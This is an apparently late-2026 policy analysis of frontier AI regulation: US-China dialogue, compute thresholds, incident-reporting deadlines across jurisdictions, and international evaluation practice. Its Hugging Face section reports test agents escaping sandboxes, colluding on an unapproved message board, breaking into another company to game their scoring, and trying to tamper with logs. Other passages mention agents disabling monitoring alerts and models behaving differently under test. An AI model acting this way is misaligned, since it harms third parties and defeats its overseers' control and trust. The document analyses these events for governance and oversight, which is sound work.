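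Experts disagree about how much the dialogue should attempt. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers both too ambitious for the next phase. According to PYMNTS's summary, MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to compare testing protocols and safeguards without making binding commitments.

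Sharing test methods can also spread dangerous knowledge, because testing whether a model can design a new pathogen requires working out what designing one involves. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) acknowledges that testing for a capability can be close to building it, but still regards methods for testing dangerous capabilities as one of the most valuable things the two countries could exchange. Methods for detecting whether a model evades human control seem a better place to start than methods for pathogens, since they would be less useful to a weapons programme.

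### A short list of shared dangers

Two proposals from 2026 go beyond exchanging information but don't depend on good relations between the two countries. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. It finds the same four worries in very different political systems: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators can't reliably control. These are almost exactly the four risks that the EU's Code requires its signatories to assess.

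The article proposes closer scrutiny of models that are trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and are far more capable than earlier ones. Developers would test these models before release and report critical incidents within about 72 hours.

The article probably exaggerates how far countries already agree. It places a Chinese tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶ FLOP, but TC260's framework grades risk by setting, capability and scale of use, not by compute. It also cites pre-release testing by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute whose framework is its own policy and doesn't bind other Chinese developers.

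The compute band could also affect the two countries very unevenly. A common estimate of training compute multiplies six operations by the number of active parameters and the number of units of training text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones in December 2024, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion units of text, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a thirtieth of the band's lower limit. Newer Chinese models may well be larger, but as long as Chinese developers get similar results from less compute, an American negotiator could object that the threshold applies mostly to American companies. A capability test would have to be the main criterion, with compute used to decide when to run it.

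A 72-hour reporting deadline would be easier to agree on because it matches New York's, and China already requires ordinary network operators to report relatively serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. But all these reports go to the developer's or operator's own government. Unless the two governments also agree on what to share through the new channel, the United States might never learn of an incident that was reported to China within four hours.

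### When to brake

The second proposal comes from Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body against money laundering. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two countries don't need to agree on privacy, censorship or military use, because neither benefits from losing control of a system that can copy itself or help cause a biological disaster. It says they should agree on warning signs instead of negotiating how fast AI may develop. These signs could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities, and unusual jumps in computing. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards, specified kinds of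 development would slow or pause.

This is more flexible than a fixed compute limit, and it imposes no burden until a warning sign appears. But it also postpones the dispute until then, when the country in the lead will have a strong incentive to argue that its safeguards are keeping up.

In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), Wagman takes the FATF as her model for enforcement. Experts would review both governments and companies. Those that complied would get trust and market access, while the others would face rising costs. She prefers this model to the nuclear comparison because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure. The FATF has changed many countries' laws without a treaty, but it has less power over large countries. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not blacklist Russia that year, despite Ukraine's request.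 Wagman herself thinks a deal between Washington and Beijing would need a broader coalition, such as the G20, to put lasting pressure on both.

### Could either side check the other?

Either country could sign an agreement and then cheat in secret. Wagman admits that perfect verification is impossible, but says that cheating only has to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, to make compliance the better choice.

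The earlier invented example of two racing countries gives an idea of how much detection that takes. In the version where both governments think the danger is fairly small, each expects to lose 1 if both hold back and 5 if both race, while one that cheats secretly gains 1. Suppose that the victim discovers the cheating early enough to join the race, so that the cheat loses 5 after all. If the chance of discovery is *d*, the cheat's expected loss is

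5*d* − (1 − *d*) = 6*d* − 1.

This is more than the loss of 1 from keeping the agreement whenever *d* is above one third. Inspectors who catch just over a third of violations could therefore be enough, even if the only penalty is the end of the deal.

That is encouraging for Wagman, but it depends on discovering the cheating early. If the cheating country already has a decisive lead when the other side finds out, joining the race won't help. False alarms are dangerous too, because a country that wrongly believes its rival is cheating will start racing.

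The most useful warning signs are the hardest to see from outside. A foreign government can get some idea of a rival's computing power from its data centres and chip purchases. But it would need people or trusted equipment inside a laboratory to learn how much of the research is done by AI, or whether a model has started to manipulate its tests. Even two American companies have struggled with a much smaller version of this problem. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

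American, Chinese and other researchers have begun to work on the problem together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss how to turn broad goals into specific claims that the other side can check, through oversight, technical proofs or the computing infrastructure. They say that these methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. An agreement to pause development would therefore rest on tools that are not all ready, but some narrower agreements need much less:

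| Agreement | What a country could gain by cheating | What the other country could check |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of incidents | It avoids blame | Its own logs, if the incident reached its computers |
| Exchange test methods | It learns without giving much back | Whether the methods work, by using them |
| Keep dangerous weights unpublished | Its developers gain users and influence abroad | Whether anybody can download the weights |
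| Pause at agreed warning signs | A possible lead in a decisive technology | Very little without access to laboratories |

These checks would also help to correct false impressions, such as the idea that nobody in China takes the risk seriously. The research group Concordia AI found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review. The increase is evidence against that idea, though it doesn't prove that developers follow the papers' advice. In the same column, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment warns that leaders who can't see what the other side is doing will "understandably assume the worst".

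A rule on publishing weights is the most promising of the stricter agreements, because everyone can see when a model has been published. Bessent's plan to keep advanced models from terrorists would achieve little without such a rule. But Chinese developers publish many of the most capable open models, and WAICO exists partly to support open-source AI, so the rule would hurt China more than the United States. Beijing would probably want something in return, most obviously looser export controls on chips.

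## One model and one incident under several legal systems

The European Union, California, New York and South Korea all use training compute to decide which models need special rules, and all expect developers to deal with serious incidents. But they treat the same model or incident quite differently.

### Two models under four laws

The formula that gave DeepSeek-V3's training compute works for planned models too. Its six operations per parameter, for each token of text (a short word or part of one), are a multiplication and an addition to run the model forwards, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Written out, it is

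training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training one with a trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table is for a hypothetical developer that sells both models in all four places and had $2 billion in revenue the previous year.

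| Law and threshold | Smaller model (4.8 × 10²⁵) | Larger model (1.8 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents | The same |
| California: 10²⁶, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | None under SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model, assess risks from internal use, report critical incidents |
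| New York, from January 2027: 10²⁶ and the same revenue test | None under the RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, file disclosures, report incidents |
| South Korea: 10²⁶ and further conditions | No risk-management duty | Assess and reduce risks and monitor incidents, if the model meets the further conditions |

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, to have a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP but adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how badly it could affect people's lives, safety or rights. When the act took effect, officials acknowledged that no model met all the conditions. Crossing the compute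 threshold is therefore not enough to trigger these duties in South Korea, whereas crossing the EU's threshold starts a two-week deadline. The act's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers many more models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2026, Epoch put three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those figures, the EU's heavier duties would cover about eighteen models and California's law three.

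If the developer of the larger model had sales of only $100 million, it would escape most of California's duties but none of the EU's. It would still have to report incidents to California. CSIS treats the revenue test as a limit on which models SB 53 covers at all, but according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, any "frontier developer" must report incidents, and only large ones must provide confidential summaries of internal risks. In South Korea, revenue helps decide only whether a foreign company needs a local representative.

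Even two laws with the same threshold could classify a model differently, because they don't count the same computation. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes the compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. California's definition covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't mention synthetic data. If the developer of the smaller model used another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, and 3 × 10²⁵ to have another model write exercises for it, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁶ by the European method. It would arguably be 7.8 × 10²⁵ by California's, which is below the state's threshold.

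### Why compute is a weakening proxy

As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, a developer that needed 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP two years ago needs 4.5 × 10²⁵ today. The smaller model in the table, trained today, would then be about as capable as the larger one trained two years ago, but California would regulate only the larger one.

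Something like this seems to have happened already, judging by Epoch's list. The three models above 10²⁶ FLOP were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, all from 2025. The list had no Anthropic model above that line, although in April 2026 Anthropic had judged its Mythos model too good at hacking for general release. Either Mythos needed less training compute than those older models or outsiders couldn't tell how much it had used, and either would be a problem for a law that relies on compute.

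Legislators have tried to cover cheaper models. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, New York legislators extended an earlier version of their bill to models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. New York dropped this rule. CSIS points out that a developer could escape it by using another technique to make a small, powerful model. A bill in Michigan instead covers models that cost more than $5 million in compute, if the developer has spent at least $100 million on models over the previous year.

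The EU's power to designate a model below the threshold is a better answer, because officials can act on what a model does without predicting how somebody will build it. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 took a small step in that direction by requiring the Attorney General to propose ways to deal with dangerous smaller developers, though covering them would still have required a new law. The final act dropped this requirement.

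### Reporting one accident

On Monday 1 March 2027, say, the developer of the larger model learns that an agent built on it has broken into the computers of a hospital group with sites in Hamburg and New York. Nobody had instructed it to. Doctors lost access to their records for a night, and a patient died as a result. The developer's deadlines are:

| Who must hear | Why | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
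| An appropriate authority, under the Californian and New York laws | Someone is still in imminent danger (24 hours) | Tuesday 2 March |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | A critical safety incident (72 hours) | Thursday 4 March |
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities | A serious cybersecurity breach (5 days) | Saturday 6 March |
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities | A death (10 days) | Thursday 11 March |
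| California's Office of Emergency Services | A death after loss of control (15 days) | Tuesday 16 March |

The European dates come from the Code of Practice. South Korea's act sets no deadline of this kind.

The EU gives developers more time to report an incident than New York, which allows 72 hours, and more time in emergencies. CSIS says that the EU allows longer than most of the American bills, but this does not hold for California's ordinary deadline, which is as long as the EU's longest. Different deadlines are mostly a nuisance, because a developer can meet them all by reporting to every authority by the earliest one that applies.

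The content of the reports is harder to reconcile. California's statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU's Code requires the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. It also requires updates every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

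An early report is also more likely to be wrong. The developer might tell New York on Thursday that the agent acted alone, then find a week later that a customer's employee had directed it. The incident might then no longer count as a loss of control under a definition like California's, but in the EU it would still count as a death that the model had led to.

Like California, the EU keeps most of this from the public, because the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. But California can share a report with its legislature, the governor and the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The recipients don't include foreign regulators, so the AI Office couldn't count on learning from California about an accident that the developer had failed to report in Europe.

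The most serious conflict is between reporting an incident fully and avoiding liability for it. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That assurance doesn't bind a court in California. A developer's lawyers may worry that the root-cause analysis they send to EU regulators will be used as evidence there, and advise the company to write as little as possible. A common form for incident reports wouldn't solve this unless the governments also agreed on how each may use what a company has told the other.

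The European Commission's draft guidance on AI incidents is meant to align European monitoring with the framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The draft covers only high-risk uses of AI, but Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* suggests that developers with duties for frontier models can still use it as a reference point.

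If the patient had survived unharmed, EU law would still require a report within five days, because the agent had carried out a serious cyberattack. California law would probably not require one, unless the damage passed $1 billion or the incident met the state's test for deceptive models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Something close to that second version happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from doing so. The agents were supposed to stay in sealed test environments, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

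METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best outside account of the incident. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had communicated through a message board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Greenblatt (2026), under the same title, adds that they worked together for days on getting the scoring system to accept cheating. The agents harmed Hugging Face, though none of this required a wish to harm it.

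Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. The intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its part on 21 July. If the victim had been a small company with poor monitoring, OpenAI might never have learned of the attack, in which case no reporting deadline would have started.

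California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. KQED also says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The last point is less clear than KQED suggests. SB 53's reporting rule for models that deceive their developers exempts only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. According to Greenblatt, the agents tried to tamper with logs. California could argue that this was deception outside the exemption, but it would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53's definition of an incident is too narrow if it takes this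 much argument to show that the law covers the best-known AI accident so far.

### California turns to older laws

On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two general laws that long predate frontier AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law concerns interference with rights that a community shares. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security.

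Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right, investigators learned through a subpoena of at least 53 incidents that OpenAI had not publicly disclosed. These may range from trivial to alarming, but regulators can't assess their severity without knowing about them.

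OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since. The first point has some force, because Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had got into three outside organisations during tests. But it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, since a company can be dishonest about a problem that its whole industry shares.

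The size of any penalty is very hard to predict. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a judge counted 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation each, the total would be $265,000. California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation, and a million such people would bring the total to $5 billion. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

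Bonta also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, which could matter more than the money. If the court agreed, a state judge would be writing safety rules for one developer after hearing evidence about one accident. Even an excellent order wouldn't apply to OpenAI's competitors, and a foreign regulator would have difficulty treating it as a standard.

Other states have opened inquiries. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August, and 15 states have jointly demanded answers from the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, whereas OpenAI describes one of the models as pre-release. This difference matters a great deal in European law.

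### Does European law cover tests before release?

The AI Office sent leading developers requests for information about their security, including whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had hit any organisation based in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Stanciuc notes that the formal investigations Bloomberg reported on 4 December could still slip to January.

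The companies' best defence is Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the EU's reporting rules, because the affected model was unreleased, the test was internal, and the duty to report applies to providers of models already on the market.

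This is a fair reading for the unreleased model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model, also took part, according to OpenAI's account quoted by KQED. If OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 had put Sol on the European market before the test, the exemption would no longer apply to Sol.

The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that exception seems hard to apply here, even though the attack was on a real company. The Act defines such testing as something a developer does to gather data outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant the agents to stay inside. The Commission would have to argue that a failed laboratory test can become a real-world test by accident.

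Another route is to treat a company's own use of a model as deployment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written before the break-in, argues that the Act doesn't cover experiments before any kind of deployment. But on Pistillo's reading, once a developer builds a general-purpose model into a system and uses that system internally, the model can count as being on the market, even if no customer ever sees it.

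On that view, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were probably exempt, because OpenAI was still evaluating them. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that other agents, which it had deployed internally, could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents may not have been exempt, because they were in use. The Commission would still need a link to Europe, such as staff there who used the system or its output. Pistillo himself calls the question open.

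A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. An evaluation of a model that a company hopes to sell looks like product research. It is also hard to call conditions controlled when hundreds of agents have left the laboratory. Pistillo admits that the comparison is imperfect, because some pure science, such as the work at CERN's particle collider, is enormous.

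The Commission may not need any of this, because the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. This looks like the Commission's strongest argument on GPT-5.6 Sol, if that model was on the market, because Article 55 also covers risks from development. Legal experts questioned in October whether the Act covers the unreleased model, and no court has decided.

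The exemption is defensible because regulators want developers to run risky tests, and a company that could be fined whenever a test went wrong might run fewer of them. But developers could be exempt from penalties and still have to report incidents. Küsters compares the problem with aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones, even though test pilots can take risks that airline pilots can't.

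A proper investigation would need much more than a written report. METR says independent researchers should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The Commission can already demand deep access when it evaluates a model, but it may not have enough staff to use that access. In July 2026, the AI Office had 38 people on its safety team and 34 on its regulation and compliance team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

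### Which differences a shared rule could remove

CSIS compared nine sets of rules for frontier models, including six American state bills and the EU's Code. It found that all nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. The rules differ mainly in which companies, models, risks and levels of harm they cover.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the drafters did not work independently. CSIS explains that the same companies, academics and campaigners took part on both sides of the Atlantic. Bengio, for example, supported California's vetoed bill and then helped write the EU's Code. The American bills also became more alike by losing their stricter parts. New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases, and both New York and California dropped compulsory outside evaluation. Illinois kept compulsory outside evaluation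 in a bill it approved in 2026, so laws need not converge on the weakest version.

Two rules differ only in wording if a developer can satisfy both with one action and neither government has to change what it protects people from. Record-keeping is an easy case. The American bills generally require developers to keep documents for the life of a model plus five years, while the EU requires ten years, so a careful company keeps them for whichever is longer. Other differences are harder:

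| Difference | Kind | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Which computation counts towards the threshold | Wording | A common counting method |
| Incident forms and deadlines | Mostly wording | One form, filed by the earliest deadline |
| A threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP | Substance | One side would have to regulate more models, or the other fewer |
| Attacks without casualties | Substance | California would have to widen its definition of an incident |
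| Manipulation of large populations | Substance | Probably nothing soon, because American legislators have left it out |
| Accidents in tests before release | Wording in origin, substance in effect | A duty to report that doesn't depend on release |

Developers can comply with both laws despite most of their substantive differences. A company that assesses manipulation under EU law breaks no California rule by doing so, and one that manages the smaller model's risks for the AI Office is free to do the same in New York. The laws are therefore already more compatible for developers than their complaints about a patchwork suggest. Places with narrower laws are worse off, because their officials never receive the information that broader laws require.

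Tests before release are the best place for a common rule. The gap exists in Europe largely because legislators tied the law to the moment when a product reaches the market, which makes sense for ordinary products that stay in the factory until they are shipped. A shared rule could require a report whenever an agent gets into somebody else's computers without permission, whether or not its developer has released the model. It would have covered both OpenAI's and Anthropic's accidents, and it would provide entries for the registry that the 400 scientists asked for in October. It also wouldn't require prior agreement on a compute threshold. However, with more than 80 alleged losses of control at one company, the rule would need a short form for minor cases so that reading reports doesn't take up most of the time of the AI Office's 38 safety staff.

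## Shared standards for assessing risk

A common rule for reporting break-ins by AI agents would need little measurement, because logs usually show whether an agent got into somebody else's computer. Most other rules for frontier models depend on test results, and one country can rely on another's results only if it knows what the testers measured. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to work on this problem. The members have since agreed on much about how to run tests, but on much less about what the results mean for risk.

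### Six aspects of a risk assessment

The network set out its approach at its first meeting, in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). Its members want assessments to have six qualities:

| Aspect | What assessors should do |
|---|---|
| Actionable | Compare the risk with criteria such as thresholds, so that the result points to particular safeguards |
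| Transparent | Disclose methods and results as far as safety, privacy and commercial interests allow |
| Comprehensive | Use several methods and connect the findings to harm in the real world |
| Multistakeholder | Involve experts in the relevant field and people whom the system may affect |
| Iterative | Repeat the assessment during development, before release and afterwards |
| Reproducible | Document the work so that outsiders can repeat and check it |

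If testers want to know whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, somebody should decide before the test which results would call for which safeguards, so that the assessment is actionable. Ideally, the testers would also publish their questions to make the assessment reproducible, but the developer could then train its next model on them, and a would-be attacker could learn from them. The statement makes allowance for sensitive information but does not specify how much to withhold.

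The network also wants estimates of risk to be falsifiable. Later events can't refute a model's score on a hacking test, so the statement, read strictly, would require something close to the risk modelling of Murray and colleagues. But the statement is soft law, and it leaves each member free to make its own trade-offs between risks and benefits.

### Three joint exercises

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. The tests were easy, and the institutes wanted to find out whether three competent teams would get the same scores.

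American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same model on a set of school mathematics problems and recorded scores of 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9% respectively. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had even used the same examples. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams shared their code and logs and found that their software extracted the model's final answers in different ways and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which cut the model's measured error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%.

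Debugging could not remove the gap between three countries' scores for the same model on a reading test. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. The Americans had spent more time improving their instructions and had asked the model to reason before answering. Their score is probably closer to what a skilled user could get from the model, and the British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get. If a law had set a threshold at 80, the model would have crossed it only in the American test.

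In February 2025, nine members, led by Singapore, took part in an exercise that tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. Literal translation was a poor way to make the tests comparable. For instance, an English name left in a Telugu prompt turns it into a mixture of two languages. The models also tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, so a grader who looked only for a flat "no" could miss a polite refusal.

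The network's third exercise concerned agents, and again nine members took part. The United States is not listed as a participant in this exercise or the one on languages. In one half of the agent exercise, testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether the models would commit fraud or leak private information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. These rates partly reflect the models' competence, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution.

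The testers also had two other models grade the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, one of these judges disagreed with human graders on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. Some disagreements were clear mistakes by the judges, such as treating a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Others came from the rules, as when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this partial compliance as a failure, while some judge models let it pass because the agent hadn't finished.

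People also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the person's name. Countries could agree on every technical detail of such a test and still score it differently, because scoring it involves judging what is acceptable as well as measuring what the agent did.

In the other half of the exercise, British, Australian and EU testers gave two open models 119 hacking tasks and ten attempts at each. The choice of tasks affected success rates more than any setting the testers changed. Removing a tool, rewording the instructions or doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt made no significant difference. More randomness in the output worsened one model's performance (Model E according to Seah and colleagues, but Model F according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security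 Institute). Faults in the test computers affected 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may be too low.

Applying these reassuring results to stronger models would be a mistake. The network's later guidance refers evaluators to British research in which larger budgets did raise success rates on hacking tasks.

### One model, two results

The number of attempts can matter more than any of these settings. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that succeeds at a certain kind of attack in more than half of its tests. One institute gives the model a single try per test, and the model succeeds 10% of the time. Another gives it ten tries and counts the test as a success if any of them works. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

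1 − (1 − 0.1)^*k*.

| Tries per test | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 65% |

The first institute finds the model far below the legal threshold and the second finds it well above, though neither has made a mistake.

A regulator can't rely on the formula to convert one result into the other, because the formula holds only if all the tasks are equally hard for the model. If the model always solves ten tasks out of a hundred and never solves the other ninety, it scores 10% on average with a single try and still 10% with ten tries. A single-try average of 10% is therefore compatible with any ten-try result from 10% to 65%, and only results for each task can narrow that range.

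Real models are often somewhere in between. Seah and colleagues found that, on the easier set of 79 hacking tasks, one model solved 39 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 45. For tasks like these, the number of attempts would change the result a good deal.

The right number of attempts depends on the harm. A criminal attacking a company from abroad may be able to try a thousand times and lose almost nothing, whereas a novice who fails to grow a virus loses weeks of work and some expensive materials. For a model trying to escape its developer's control, a single success might be enough. Testers therefore need some idea of how a dangerous capability would lead to harm before they can choose a sensible protocol for testing it.

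### Agreement on method, less on risk

The network's members have been more hesitant about this. In December 2025 they removed the word "safety" from its name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

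In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on. Evaluators should state their purpose before they start, explain their methods, report uncertainty, check their results for faults and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The members left open whether evaluations should use "risk models", which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes as theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. Supporters said that these models tie tests to concrete scenarios. Others pointed out that some evaluations, such as public benchmarks, don't measure risk at all.

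The 2024 statement asked that risk assessments be connected to real-world harms. Treating that connection as optional would be a step back for tests of dangerous capabilities, because it would leave regulators with precise scores and no agreed way to use them.

The network's first detailed guidance followed in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which uses the network's new initials, builds on draft practices from the American standards agency NIST and is for independent evaluators who run automatically graded tests. Evaluators should use the same scoring rules for every model, but may adapt their instructions to each one when measuring the most it can do. To avoid tuning a model to the test, they should divide the questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for improving the instructions, and the remaining 20–30% only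 for the final score. They should also check automatic graders against human graders and keep full logs.

NAAIMES tells evaluators that the number of attempts affects the result and that they should document how they combine attempts, but it doesn't prescribe a number. Both institutes in the invented example could therefore follow the guidance and still disagree. A foreign regulator who read their documentation would understand why, which is an improvement, but would still need a common protocol before accepting either result as proof that the model was above or below the threshold.

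The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results, how to test safeguards, most of the problems specific to testing agents, or studies of how much a model helps people cause harm. These are among the things regulators most need to know about. The guidance was published in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will focus particularly on agents next.

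Even a perfectly standardised test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues warn that test results before release are an unreliable guide to how a model behaves in use. NAAIMES accepts that evaluators can't rule out such a difference. A model may write that it thinks it is being tested, but it may also notice without writing so.

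Shared tests could make the problem worse. If ten institutes use the same questions, developers have more chances to train on them, intentionally or not, and all ten governments could rely on the same misleading result. The institutes would do better to share a protocol but each write their own secret questions. This would also fit the Canadian institute's advice that evaluators be open about aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about weapons.

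### What companies have promised

Developers' safety frameworks are the other obvious source for a common standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve of them with practices from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, with two doing the initial scoring and two others reviewing it.

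Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion:

| What they assessed | Median | Best of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: security, safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
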